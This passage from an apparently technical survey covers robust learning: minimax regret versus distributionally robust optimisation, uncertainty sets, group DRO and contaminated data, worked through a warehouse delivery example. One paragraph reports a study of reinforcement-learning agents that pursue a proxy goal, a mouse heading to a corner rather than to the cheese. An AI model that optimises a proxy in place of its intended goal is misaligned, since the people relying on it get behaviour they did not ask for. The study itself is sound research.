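Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2024), in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, prove a more general result. They define a distance between whole learning problems, the Risk distance, and show that the minimum risks of two problems differ by no more than this distance. They bound the effects of changing the loss, distribution and class separately, then add the bounds using the triangle inequality. They compare models by the losses they incur, so two networks with identical losses count as the same even if their parameters are very different. This avoids the problem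 with unbounded parameters in some cases, but makes the distance harder to calculate. Mémoli et al. present the distance as a tool for proofs and expect computing it exactly to be NP-hard in general.

### When the model jumps and the minimum doesn't

A small change in the data can greatly change the best model while barely changing the minimum risk. Suppose there are two deliveries of about 1 tonne, one taking 1 hour and the other 3 hours, and the learner minimises absolute error. If the scale reads 1.01 tonnes for the quick delivery and 1 tonne for the slow one, the best slope is 0.99 and the minimum risk is 1.005. If the extra 0.01 tonnes is on the slow delivery instead, the best slope is 2.97 and the minimum risk is 0.985.

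The Wasserstein distance between the two datasets is only 0.01, and the minimum moves by 0.02. But the forecast for a 10-tonne lorry goes from about 10 hours to about 30. If the loads were exact, every slope between 1 and 3 would fit equally well, so a slight change in the scale determines whether the best fit is 1 or 3.

A designer who needs a stable model needs an extra condition, such as a risk that rises steeply enough around its minimum. Suppose that in the assumed problem

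$$R(w)-R(w^*)\ \ge\ c\,(w-w^*)^2,$$

and that the perturbation changes the risk of every slope by at most $\delta$. The new minimiser $\tilde w$ then has an original risk at most $2\delta$ above the minimum, so $|\tilde w-w^*|\le\sqrt{2\delta/c}$. Squared error on the warehouse records has $c=3$, so a change of 0.06 in the risk moves the slope by at most 0.2. In the example with two deliveries, the risk is nearly flat between slopes 1 and 3, so no useful $c$ exists.

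Conversely, in the earlier example, flipping a fifth of the labels at random raises the minimum by 0.16 without changing the best model. Mémoli and colleagues' bound for this kind of noise allows a change of 0.20. So the minimum alone is little help in deciding whether to replace a model.

### Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

If the model must stay fixed, the designer still has to choose what to compare across circumstances. The robust counterpart compares losses, which can go wrong when some circumstances are harder than others for reasons no model can change.

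Suppose a designer has two candidate models and two populations to consider. The lowest achievable error is 40% on the hard population, perhaps because the features carry little information about the label, and 5% on the easy one.

| | Hard population | Easy population | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error | 0.40 | 0.05 | |
| Error of model A | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Error of model B | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
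| Regret of model A | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Regret of model B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Minimizing worst-case loss selects A, whose worst-case loss is 0.42 compared with 0.45 for B. Minimizing worst-case regret selects B, whose worst-case regret is 0.05 compared with 0.25 for A. With a thousand people from each population, A makes 30 fewer errors than B in the hard population and 240 more in the easy one. Those 240 errors don't affect the robust counterpart because the easy population is never the worst case.

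*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) makes this argument for distribution shift in general. In its example, the learner must guess a number under squared error and can choose only 0.3 or 0.6. Under one distribution the number is always 0.1, and under the other it is 0 or 1 with equal chance. DRO picks 0.6, because the second distribution has the larger loss for either guess, and 0.6 is slightly closer to its mean of 0.5. The worst regret of that choice is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for 0.3.

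They also give a case where DRO is arguably right. One model has a loss of 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.9 under the second. Another has a loss just above 0.5 under the first and 0.4 under the second. A third has losses of 0 and 1, so regret under the first distribution is measured against it. Minimax regret selects the first model because its loss is slightly lower than the second model's under the first distribution, but hardly anyone would want that model, since its loss is much higher under the second distribution.

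Their main theorem concerns learning from $m$ data points when the distribution in use is one of a finite list of reweightings of the training distribution. If the loss is bounded and Lipschitz, and no data point is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in training, then with high probability

$$\sup_Q \mathrm{Regret}(\hat h;Q)\ \le\ \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\sup_Q \mathrm{Regret}(h;Q)+O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

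leaving out factors for the complexity of the class and the length of the list. So if any model in the class has a small regret everywhere, the learned model does too, given enough data. With squared error and a convex class, the extra term shrinks as fast as $B/m$ when the best worst-case regret is near zero. Agarwal and Zhang construct a pair of distributions for which DRO's worst-case loss still approaches its optimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt m$. Regret has an advantage here because subtracting the loss of the best model on the same data removes much of the sampling noise.

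### Later evidence on uneven noise

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) uses data from several known environments, such as different sites or periods. If the model class contains the true average response for each environment, regret under squared error equals the squared distance between the model and that response. Regret then does not depend on the noise level of each environment, so minimax regret gives the same model as worst-case squared error would without noise.

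They also prove that the worst regret over all mixtures of the training environments is no greater than the worst regret over the environments themselves. This is because a fixed model's loss on a mixture is the average of its losses on the parts, and no single model can have a lower loss on the mixture than the average of the lowest losses achievable on each part. In the example with two populations, model B therefore has a regret of at most 0.05 on any mixture of them. If the distribution of the features stays the same and the class is rich enough, the guarantee extends to environments whose average response is a blend of those seen in training, even if their noise is different. For worst-case squared error, this extension can fail when noise levels vary.

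In an experiment in *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026), the regret objective wins even when the score is worst-case error. The task is to compress data from several domains into 5 or 10 dimensions and reconstruct them. When the amount of noise in the training data differed between domains, the regret objective approximately recovered the solution it had found without noise. The worst-case error objective fitted the noise, and its worst reconstruction error on new observations without the added noise went up. This is good evidence for regret when the noise is an artefact of how the training data were collected. It doesn't settle which objective to use when the noise will also be present in deployment and will harm people.

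Regret has also proved useful in reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study agents that learn a proxy for the intended goal. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the same corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" scores almost as well as "go to the cheese". If mazes with the cheese elsewhere make up no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of training, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score can still go to the corner in all of them. By contrast, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any distribution over the mazes.

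The worst-case score doesn't give the same protection. If one maze has its cheese walled off, every policy scores zero there, so good and bad policies have the same worst-case score. In grid-world experiments, training methods that search for high-regret mazes were more robust than ordinary training, but they did not always find a minimax-regret policy. The theorem also assumes the reward is correct in the rare mazes that matter, where a designer is most likely to have got it wrong.

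### What the comparator changes

Regret depends on what error the designer considers attainable. Suppose someone finds a new measurement that would reduce the unavoidable error in the hard population from 0.40 to 0.10, but neither A nor B uses it. A's worst regret is now 0.32 and B's is 0.35, so A is the minimax-regret choice. The choice changes from B to A when the unavoidable error in the hard population falls below 0.20. A designer who underestimates this error can end up with the wrong model, even with perfect measurements of A and B.

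A narrow comparator class can also leave a model's limitations out of its regret. On the correct warehouse records with squared error, the capped slope of 1.5 has zero regret against the other slopes the controller can store, but a regret of 0.75 against all slopes. The smaller class is the fair comparison if nobody can replace the controller, while regret against all slopes measures how much a new controller could reduce the loss.

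Regret also depends on what information is used to choose the comparator. The regret defined above is ex-ante, because its comparator is chosen using the distribution but not the individual outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) instead uses ex-post regret, where the comparator is the best decision for each separate outcome. In the population example, if the comparator could be a different rule for each person, chosen after seeing that person's label, it would make no errors. Regret would then equal error, and A would again be the better choice.

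Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, study ex-ante regret over Wasserstein balls. They return to the newsvendor, who buys newspapers at 0.10 and sells them at 2. In the reference model, demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The order-2 Wasserstein ball around this model has radius 10.

| Method | Papers ordered | Worst expected profit | Worst regret |
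|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

DRO's worst-case profit is 0.21 higher than that of ERM, which uses no protection, but its regret is also higher. The minimax-regret order is larger than the ERM order because an unsold newspaper costs only 0.10, while a missed sale costs 1.90. If newspapers cost more, the minimax-regret order can be smaller than the ERM order.

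Fiechtner and Blanchet also find that minimising worst-case regret often gives the same decision as ERM. When the loss is quadratic in the decision and the data jointly, and strictly convex in the decision, the ERM solution minimises worst-case regret at every radius, for Wasserstein distances of order 2 or more. Guessing a single number under squared error is one example. For other smooth losses with a unique ERM solution, the regret-optimal decision differs very little from the ERM solution when the radius is small. In these cases, a designer who reports optimising for regret may have deployed plain ERM.

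When several rules fit the data equally well, the smallest worst-case regret can jump as soon as the features are allowed to move. In the warehouse rule with both tonnes and pallets, for example, the old records can't separate the two weights. The smallest worst-case regret is 0 at radius zero, but Fiechtner and Blanchet's result for least squares implies that it jumps to about 0.67 at any positive radius. A comparator with weights of $-998$ on tonnes and 1,000 on pallets can fit the 5-hour delivery exactly if its pallet count is 2.001 instead of 2. Such a comparator isn't a serious alternative, and limiting the size of the weights removes the jump.

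Regret is also harder to compute than worst-case loss. For a finite list of distributions, Agarwal and Zhang first find the best model for each one, then alternate between refitting on a weighted blend and raising the weight of the distributions where regret is high. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the list. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that, over a Wasserstein ball, even evaluating the regret of a single decision is NP-hard when the loss is the maximum of several linear functions, although the worst-case loss remains tractable. They offer exact algorithms for moderately sized problems and a convex approximation for larger ones.

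### Matching the aim to the decision

Sensitivity analysis is the right aim when the learner will detect the change and can retrain before much harm occurs, but not when a model will run for a year without being updated. It also helps with planning, since the terms of the joint bound roughly indicate whether better scales, a finer controller or a more accurate loss would reduce the uncertainty most.

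The robust counterpart fits when the loss must not exceed a set limit. Wang and colleagues include such a limit in their definition of robustness, and also require that small changes in conditions cause only small changes in performance. If a regulator allows at most 43% error in either population, model A passes and model B fails, despite B's low regret. Kuhn and colleagues connect the worst-case criterion to ambiguity aversion, which leads many people to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls rather than one with an unknown mix. This helps explain why users want worst-case guarantees, but it doesn't show that the guarantee is worth its drawbacks in a particular case.

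Minimax regret is better when circumstances differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the model and the designer can estimate the best attainable loss in each. If the limit were 50% instead of 43%, both models would meet it and the case for B would be strong. The designer can combine the aims by discarding every model that exceeds the limit and choosing the one with the least regret among the rest.

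All of this assumes the designer trusts the training data. If the data are contaminated, the worst nearby distribution may be even further from the clean source than the data are, and optimistic training can be the better choice.

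## Specifying the uncertainty set for the data

Even if the training records are sound, the designer has to specify how the data encountered in use may differ from them. The warehouse's scale might misread every load slightly or a few loads badly. Or the scale might be accurate but the mix of suppliers might change. Each case calls for a different uncertainty set, and the set determines the training problem the designer has to solve. In most of what follows, only the features change and the labels keep their recorded values.

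### A separate set around each point

The narrowest choice gives each record $z_i$ its own set $\mathcal U_i$ of altered versions:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ \sup_{\tilde z\in\mathcal U_i}L(\tilde z,h).$$

The supremum is inside the sum because a change to one record does not limit changes to the others. The supremum is itself a loss function, so the problem is ERM with a harsher loss. In Pfau and Jung's binary classification example, this loss is 1 if the classifier mislabels any allowed version of the features and 0 otherwise.

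With absolute error and a linear rule $h(x)=w\cdot x$, the harsher loss has a simple formula. Let the features change by any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\lambda$. The prediction then changes by $w\cdot\delta$, which is at most $\lambda\|w\|_*$. Here $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over changes of size 1. The worst change pushes the prediction further from the label, so

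$$\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\lambda}|y-w\cdot(x+\delta)|=|y-w\cdot x|+\lambda\|w\|_*.$$

The loss summed over the whole dataset increases by exactly $m\lambda\|w\|_*$, a result that appears in Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*. If every warehouse load may be off by 0.3 tonnes, the errors for slope 2 can grow from 0, 1 and 1 hours to 0.6, 1.6 and 1.6 hours.

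With several features, the norm also matters. If $\lambda$ limits the change in each feature separately, the dual norm is $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. If $\lambda$ limits the sum of the changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. In the warehouse example, the weights $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ on tonnes and pallets fit the old records equally well. When both readings can be off by $\lambda$, the two rules have the same worst case. When the two errors together cannot exceed $\lambda$, they raise the worst-case error per record by only $\lambda$ for $(1,1)$ but by $2\lambda$ for $(2,0)$. A designer who expects one faulty reading at a time therefore has a reason to split the weight, although this reasoning does not cover the new supplier who packs two pallets per tonne.

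Errors in the labels can be handled the same way. If each recorded time may also be off by half an hour, the worst-case absolute error at every record grows by 0.5, whatever the slope, so the best slope stays the same. With squared error the best slope can change, because adding 0.5 to a large error raises its square by more than adding 0.5 to a small one.

For neural networks the inner supremum has no formula, and developers approximate it by adversarial training:

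1. Take a batch of training inputs and compute how the loss changes with each input.
2. Move each input a short way in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back if it leaves its set. Repeat this a few times.
3. Update the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

The search finds a bad input but not necessarily the worst one. The loss at that input is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a stronger attack may still succeed.

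Adversarial training is also a form of DRO. Kuhn and colleagues show that, for bounded data and under mild conditions on the loss, it solves the DRO problem over a ball in the order-infinity Wasserstein distance. This distance is the furthest that any mass has to move, so every point may move by up to the radius.

Separate sets are suitable when an attacker can edit every input, or when a manufacturer guarantees the accuracy of each reading. They are too pessimistic if only a few readings will be wrong. Each set must also be small enough that the true label is the same throughout it. Pfau and Jung note that a classifier whose answer never changes within some fixed distance of any possible input must give the same answer everywhere. A series of short steps connects any two inputs, and the answer cannot change at any step. Designers can therefore require this kind of robustness only near the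 data.

### Changes coupled across the dataset

A designer may know a limit on the total error but not which records it affects. Let $X$ be the feature table, with records as rows and features as columns. Let $u^{(j)}$ be the change in column $j$, with $\|u^{(j)}\|_1\le\eta$, so that the absolute changes to each feature add up to at most $\eta$ over all records. A large change to one record now leaves less room for changes to the others, so the supremum can no longer go inside the sum over records.

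With absolute error and a linear rule, the penalty $\eta|w|$ from the warehouse example extends to any number of features. Write $e=y-Xw$ for the errors on the recorded data. By the triangle inequality,

$$\Big\|e-\sum_jw_ju^{(j)}\Big\|_1\ \le\ \|e\|_1+\sum_j|w_j|\,\|u^{(j)}\|_1\ \le\ \|e\|_1+\eta\|w\|_1.$$

To reach this bound, spend the whole budget on one record $k$. If its error $e_k$ is positive or zero, lower each feature with a positive weight by $\eta$ and raise each feature with a negative weight by $\eta$. If $e_k$ is negative, do the opposite. The prediction moves by $\eta\|w\|_1$ away from the label, so this record's absolute error grows by exactly that amount and the other errors stay the same. The robust problem is therefore

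$$\min_w\ \sum_{i=1}^m|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\eta\|w\|_1.$$

The penalty appears once for the whole dataset, so each of the $m$ points accounts for $(\eta/m)\|w\|_1$. Pfau and Jung instead give the robust loss at a single point as $|y-h(x)|+\eta\|w\|_1$. Summing this over the dataset gives a penalty of $m\eta\|w\|_1$, which is too large by a factor of $m$. Their formula would be correct if every feature of every record could change by $\eta$, which is an example of separate sets.

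The factor matters even with three records. For $\eta=0.9$, the correct total at slope 2 is 3.8, and 2 is the best slope. If $\eta$ is applied at every point, the total at slope 2 is 7.4, and the best slope falls to 1.5. With 10,000 records, the penalty would be 10,000 times what the designer intended.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, prove the result for any norm of the error vector, provided the same norm measures the change in each column. They call these sets "uncoupled" because the change in one feature doesn't limit the change in another, but Pfau and Jung call them "coupled" because the changes to different records share a budget.

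If the norm is Euclidean and column $j$ may change by up to $c_j$, the objective becomes $\|y-Xw\|_2+\sum_jc_j|w_j|$. When all the $c_j$ are equal, this is essentially the Lasso, a widely used method that minimises squared error plus a multiple of $\|w\|_1$. The two problems have the same solutions if the multiple is adjusted.

The Lasso often sets some weights to exactly zero, and the uncertainty set helps explain why. Suppose feature $j$ has weight zero and the rule based on the other features has errors $e$. Feature $j$ can reduce those errors only through the part of its column along $e$. If this part is no longer than $c_j$, an adversary can remove it, and the best weight for the feature is still zero. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the result similarly, as a rule that relies only on the most stable features.

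But this doesn't make the Lasso stable in every sense. Algorithmic stability means that removing one training record barely changes an algorithm's losses, and Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions cannot have this property. The uncertainty set covers errors in the features, not the removal of a record.

Whether an uncertainty set matches a penalty exactly also depends on the loss. Suppose every load may be off by 0.3 tonnes, and the designer minimises the square root of the total squared error. The worst case adds 0.93 to the root at slope 2, or 0.46 per unit of slope, but 0.60 at slope 1.5, or 0.40 per unit, so no penalty proportional to the slope matches both. With absolute error, the worst case adds 0.9 to the total per unit of slope at every slope.

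Bertsimas and Copenhaver identify which combinations of loss and uncertainty set make the robust problem equivalent to a penalised one. For other combinations, they show that the two problems may have no solution in common, however the designer tunes them. In those cases, a penalty of the right general form only approximates the protection that the robust problem gives.

### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball of order 1 limits the average distance that mass may move. The bound from the Lipschitz constant $K(h)$ showed that the risk rises by at most $K(h)\,\varepsilon$ at radius $\varepsilon$. For a linear rule with absolute error this bound is exact, and the problem becomes

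$$\min_w\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

Moving the features of a point by $\delta$ changes its loss by at most $|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_*\|\delta\|$. The distances average at most $\varepsilon$, so the average loss rises by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Moving a single record by $m\varepsilon$ in the direction that shifts its prediction away from its label fastest reaches this bound, because that record's loss rises by $m\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and the average rises by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$.

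Kuhn and colleagues prove the same equality for every convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, provided the data may take any value. In general no distribution attains the worst case. The Huber loss, for example, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so it reaches its maximum slope only far from the label. An adversary can approach the bound by moving a shrinking fraction of the probability mass further and further away. If the data cannot go that far, for example because no lorry carries 500 tonnes, the penalty is only an upper bound and may be more cautious than necessary.

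These small, distant masses make a Wasserstein ball of order 1 much more pessimistic than separate sets in classification. Take the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ with labels $y=\pm1$, and suppose $y\,w\cdot x=5$ at every point and $\|w\|_*=1$. If every point may move by 1, the average loss can rise from 0.007 to 0.018. Over a Wasserstein ball of radius 1, the worst-case loss is 1.007, because the adversary can leave nearly all the points in place and move a few very far to the wrong side.

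Squared error has no finite worst case at all. Take a point with error $e_i$ and move a fraction $q$ of its mass by a distance $\varepsilon'/q$, so that the cost is $\varepsilon'$ per unit of its mass. If the move is in the worst direction, the moved part contributes

$$q\Big(|e_i|+\frac{\varepsilon'}{q}\|w\|_*\Big)^2=q\,e_i^2+2\varepsilon'|e_i|\,\|w\|_*+\frac{\varepsilon'^2\|w\|_*^2}{q}.$$

The last term grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, although the transport cost stays the same. If $\varepsilon'=0.3$ at every warehouse record and the slope is 2, this term is 36 when 1% of the mass moves by 30 tonnes, and 3,600 when 0.01% moves by 3,000 tonnes. The worst case is infinite for any nonzero slope, so DRO would choose the rule that predicts zero hours for every lorry.

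One remedy is to use order 2, which makes long moves more expensive. The worst mean squared error is then

$$\Big(\sqrt{R(w;\hat P)}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)^2.$$

The triangle inequality for root-mean-square errors shows that it cannot be higher. An adversary reaches this bound by moving each point in proportion to that point's error.

The table gives the worst cases for the warehouse rule with slope 2 when only the loads can change. Without any change, the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are both 0.67.

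| Allowed change in the loads | Worst mean absolute error | Worst mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Each load by up to 0.3 tonnes | 1.27 | 1.83 |
| Wasserstein ball of order 2, radius 0.3 | 1.27 | 2.01 |
| Three loads by 0.9 tonnes in total | 1.27 | 2.95 |
| Wasserstein ball of order 1, radius 0.3 | 1.27 | infinite |

With absolute error, the choice among these sets makes no difference, because each extra tenth of a tonne in the worst direction adds the same amount to the error. With squared error, an adversary can increase the error more by concentrating the change, so the worst case depends on how much concentration the set allows. The third and fourth rows both allow an average change of 0.3 tonnes per delivery, but the worst case is finite only in the third row, because the altered dataset there must still have three equally weighted records.

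A Wasserstein ball suits a designer who expects measurements to drift or new inputs to be close to the old ones but not identical to them. The designer also has to choose the distance, and can use it to include what they know about the threat. Features need sensible units, because the same misreading of a load is a thousand times as large in kilograms as in tonnes. If the labels are reliable, the designer can set the distance between points with different labels to infinity, as the calculations above did.

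For nonlinear models, the Lipschitz constant of the loss still gives an upper bound, but Kuhn and colleagues note that computing this constant is NP-hard even for some convex losses.

### Augmentation, penalties and smaller classes

Developers can regularise by adding altered copies of the data (data augmentation), adding a penalty to the loss, or shrinking the model class. Pfau and Jung call these approaches essentially equivalent because they all reduce the size of the model relative to the amount of data.

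Replace each record with two copies, one with the load 1 tonne higher and one with it 1 tonne lower. The average squared error of the two copies is

$$\tfrac12\left[(y-w(x+1))^2+(y-w(x-1))^2\right]=(y-wx)^2+w^2.$$

The terms in which the two changes have opposite signs cancel, leaving a penalty on the squared slope, which totals $3w^2$ over three records. ERM on the six copies gives a slope of $36/24=1.5$, the same as this penalty and the controller's cap gave earlier.

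The step from a penalty to a smaller class works for any penalty. Suppose $\hat w$ minimises $R(w;\hat P)+\alpha\,\Omega(w)$, where $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\alpha>0$ its weight. Then $\hat w$ also minimises the empirical risk over all $w$ with $\Omega(w)\le\Omega(\hat w)$, because any model in that class with a lower empirical risk would also have a lower penalised total. The limit $\Omega(\hat w)$ depends on the data, which is why the cap and the penalty gave different slopes once a record contained the typing error.

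A penalty can also protect against misread features, so a designer who picks one by habit has often chosen an uncertainty set without realising it. The designer can work out which errors that set covers.

However, ordinary augmentation averages over the altered copies, while a robust method uses the worst one. With absolute error and copies shifted by 0.3 tonnes up and down, the average loss at slope 2 is 0.6 for the delivery that the rule fits exactly. It remains 1 for each of the other two, because one shift increases the error by as much as the other reduces it. The total is 2.6, compared with 3.8 in the worst case. Adversarial training avoids this cancellation by using only the copies that increase the loss, but it has to produce new ones as the model changes.

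### Divergence balls

A divergence ball leaves every record as it is and changes only the weights. Let $L_i$ be the loss at record $i$. The problem is

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^mq_iL_i,$$

where the maximum is over all weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$ within the budget $r$.

For the chi-squared divergence, write $q_i=(1+t_i)/m$. The $t_i$ must average zero, and their squares may average at most $r$. Let $\bar L$ be the mean of the losses and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The reweighting adds the average of $t_i(L_i-\bar L)$ to the risk, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\sqrt r\,\sigma$. The adversary attains it with $t_i=\sqrt r\,(L_i-\bar L)/\sigma$, as long as no weight becomes negative. The worst-case risk is then

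$$\bar L+\sqrt r\,\sigma.$$

The warehouse rule with slope 2 has absolute errors of 0, 1 and 1, so $\bar L=0.67$ and $\sigma=0.47$. At $r=0.25$, the weight of the perfectly predicted delivery falls from 0.33 to 0.10, the other two weights rise to 0.45 each, and the worst-case risk is 0.90. At $r=0.5$, the weight of the perfectly predicted delivery is 0 and the worst-case risk is 1. A larger radius does not increase the risk further, because no record has an error above 1.

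Kuhn and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound at every radius. For bounded losses and a small radius, other smooth divergences give nearly the same formula; the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, has $\sqrt{2r}$ in place of $\sqrt r$. Divergence-ball DRO therefore favours models whose losses vary little from record to record. Adding a variance penalty directly can turn an easy convex problem into an NP-hard one, whereas the worst case over a divergence ball is convex whenever the original loss is. This is a good reason to use a divergence ball even when the designer mainly wants less variable losses.

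Divergence balls suit problems where the proportions in the data are uncertain. They need no distance between records, so they also work for text or categories that have no natural units. Their main weakness is that they put the most weight on the largest losses, some of which may come from mistyped records.

### When reweighting returns the ERM classifier

In classification, a divergence ball can fail to change anything. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, first consider the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An adversary who reweights individual points will raise the weight of all the mistakes equally, because they all have the same loss. If a classifier is wrong on a share $a$ of the data, the chi-squared formula gives a worst-case error of

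$$a+\sqrt{r\,a(1-a)},$$

until this reaches 1. At $r=0.25$, an error of 10% becomes 25% and an error of 20% becomes 40%. The worst-case error increases with the ordinary error, so the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training distribution is also the best under DRO. Hu and colleagues prove this for divergence balls in general, as long as the worst-case error is below 1.

This also means the worst-case error doesn't depend on where the mistakes are. Suppose two equally large groups of people use a system. One classifier is wrong on 10% of each group, and another is wrong on 20% of one group and never wrong on the other. Both have an ordinary error of 10% and a worst-case error of 25%, but most designers would consider the second riskier if the groups' proportions can change.

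Developers usually minimise a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, such as the logistic loss, because the 0-1 loss jumps between 0 and 1 and gives an optimiser no useful gradient. For a family of common substitutes, Hu and colleagues prove that DRO still has a solution that predicts the same labels as the best classifier for the training distribution. This result assumes that the true distribution is known and that the model class contains every possible rule.

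For a restricted class and finite data, the result is weaker. A solution of the DRO problem is then also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which increases the influence of points with large losses. With linear models and convex losses, it is a global minimum of that ERM problem. But the steeper loss can give a different classifier from the original one. So the paper shows that DRO and ERM have the same target in classification, but not that they always return the same model. In regression, where the same loss usually serves for training and testing, the steeper loss can provide real protection, but it also makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

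The experiments by Hu and colleagues fit this reading. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5 and 50 random splits of each dataset. DRO had a higher average test error than ERM on all eight, for example 11.5% against 10.0% on MNIST handwritten digits and 30.8% against 25.2% on satellite images. Evidently the two methods did not produce identical classifiers, and the extra pessimism of DRO made its classifiers slightly worse.

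### Named groups

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to reweight each point separately. They propose that the designer sort the data into groups, for instance by label, place or time of collection, and that every point in a group get the same weight. This assumes that the proportions of the groups may change while the data within each group stay the same. With the chi-squared divergence and a small enough radius, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the risk across groups. At $r=0.25$, the worst-case error is now 10% for the classifier that is wrong on 10% of each group and 15% for the one with uneven errors.

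With the labels as groups, this method lowered the worst-case error on seven of the same eight datasets. On images of letters, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% under ERM to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. On the satellite images, the worst-case error didn't improve, and the ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2%. The researchers measured the worst case with the same groups, divergence and radius as in training, so the results show that the method does what it was designed to do, but not that it works when the designer has specified the shift incorrectly.

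Group DRO removes the limit on how far the proportions may change:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{g}\ R_g(h),$$

where $R_g(h)$ is the average loss in group $g$. As with regret, protecting the worst group also protects every mixture of the groups. During training, an algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the model on the weighted data.

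Sagawa and colleagues applied this to neural networks in 2019. One of their tests was Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs of birds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land, so the background usually predicts the label. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM classified 97% of the test images correctly overall, but only 60% of those in its worst group.

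Group DRO alone raised the worst group's accuracy to 77%, and adding a strong penalty on the network's weights raised it to 85%. With the same penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 21%. Without strong regularisation, a large network can fit every training image, including the 56 unusual ones. Every group's training loss is then near zero, so the worst-group objective has almost no loss left to reduce. The penalty prevents the network from memorising the small group, so the group weights can influence what it learns.

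In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues compared Group DRO with simply balancing the data. One of their methods discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves $4\times56=224$ images, less than 5% of the training set. Balancing reached 89% accuracy on the worst group and Group DRO 87%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of Group DRO. Even ERM reached about 85% when the researchers used worst-group accuracy to choose its settings. So much of Group DRO's apparent advantage over ERM in the earlier comparison probably came from how researchers had selected the models.

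Group DRO did better than balancing, however, on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on the worst group was about 78%, compared with about 69% for balancing. Balancing equalises the number of examples, but groups of equal size can still differ in difficulty, and only Group DRO adjusts for that. Waterbirds is now mainly of historical interest because its groups are known in advance, its shortcut is artificial, and simple methods solve most of it.

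Some work from 2025 and 2026, including the studies of random forests and low-rank approximations described earlier, keeps the named groups but minimises the worst regret across them instead of the worst loss. These two studies address a weakness of group DRO, which picks model A in the example with a hard and an easy population.

Someone who can name the groups should therefore try balancing first, since it takes little compute and has no radius to set. Group DRO is worth the extra work if a group still does badly after balancing and a better model could plausibly help it. If the group does badly because its labels are noisy, minimising regret is the better option. None of these methods protects a group that nobody has named, such as the new supplier's deliveries before the first one arrives.

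## Contaminated training data followed by a shift in use

The sets described so far rely on the training records being correct and the distribution changing later. If some records are wrong, a ball around the training data has the wrong centre, and training against the worst distribution in the ball can give those records even more influence.

### Why the timing decides the objective

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe both problems as games that differ in who moves first. With a shift in use, the designer picks a model and an adversary then picks the distribution, which gives the min-max objective of DRO. With contamination, the adversary has already moved. The designer sees the altered sample, which still carries information about the clean source, and can try to undo the damage. This leads to a min-min objective:

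$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\ R(h;Q),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of distributions that could have been the source before the contamination.

Suppose a model has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 on four records, and the set contains every reweighting that gives no record a weight above 1/3. ERM weights all four equally and gets an average loss of 4. The worst reweighting puts 1/3 on each of the losses 2, 3 and 10, for an average of 5. The best puts 1/3 on each of 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2. The worst case therefore gives the outlier more weight than ERM does, while the best case discards it. The average of 5 is the one to worry about if the loss of 10 comes from a rare but real kind of delivery, but 2 is closer to the truth if it comes from a typing error.

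The warehouse records show how this affects the learned rule. The last of the three deliveries is mistyped as 14 hours, the loss is squared error, and no record can have a weight above 1/2.

| Objective | Learned slope | Average squared error on the correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Min-min | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| ERM | 4 | 12.67 |
| Min-max | 4.25 | 15.85 |

Min-min drops the mistyped record and fits the other two. Min-max drops the 1-tonne delivery and predicts a time midway between 3 and 14 hours, so it does worse than using no protection.

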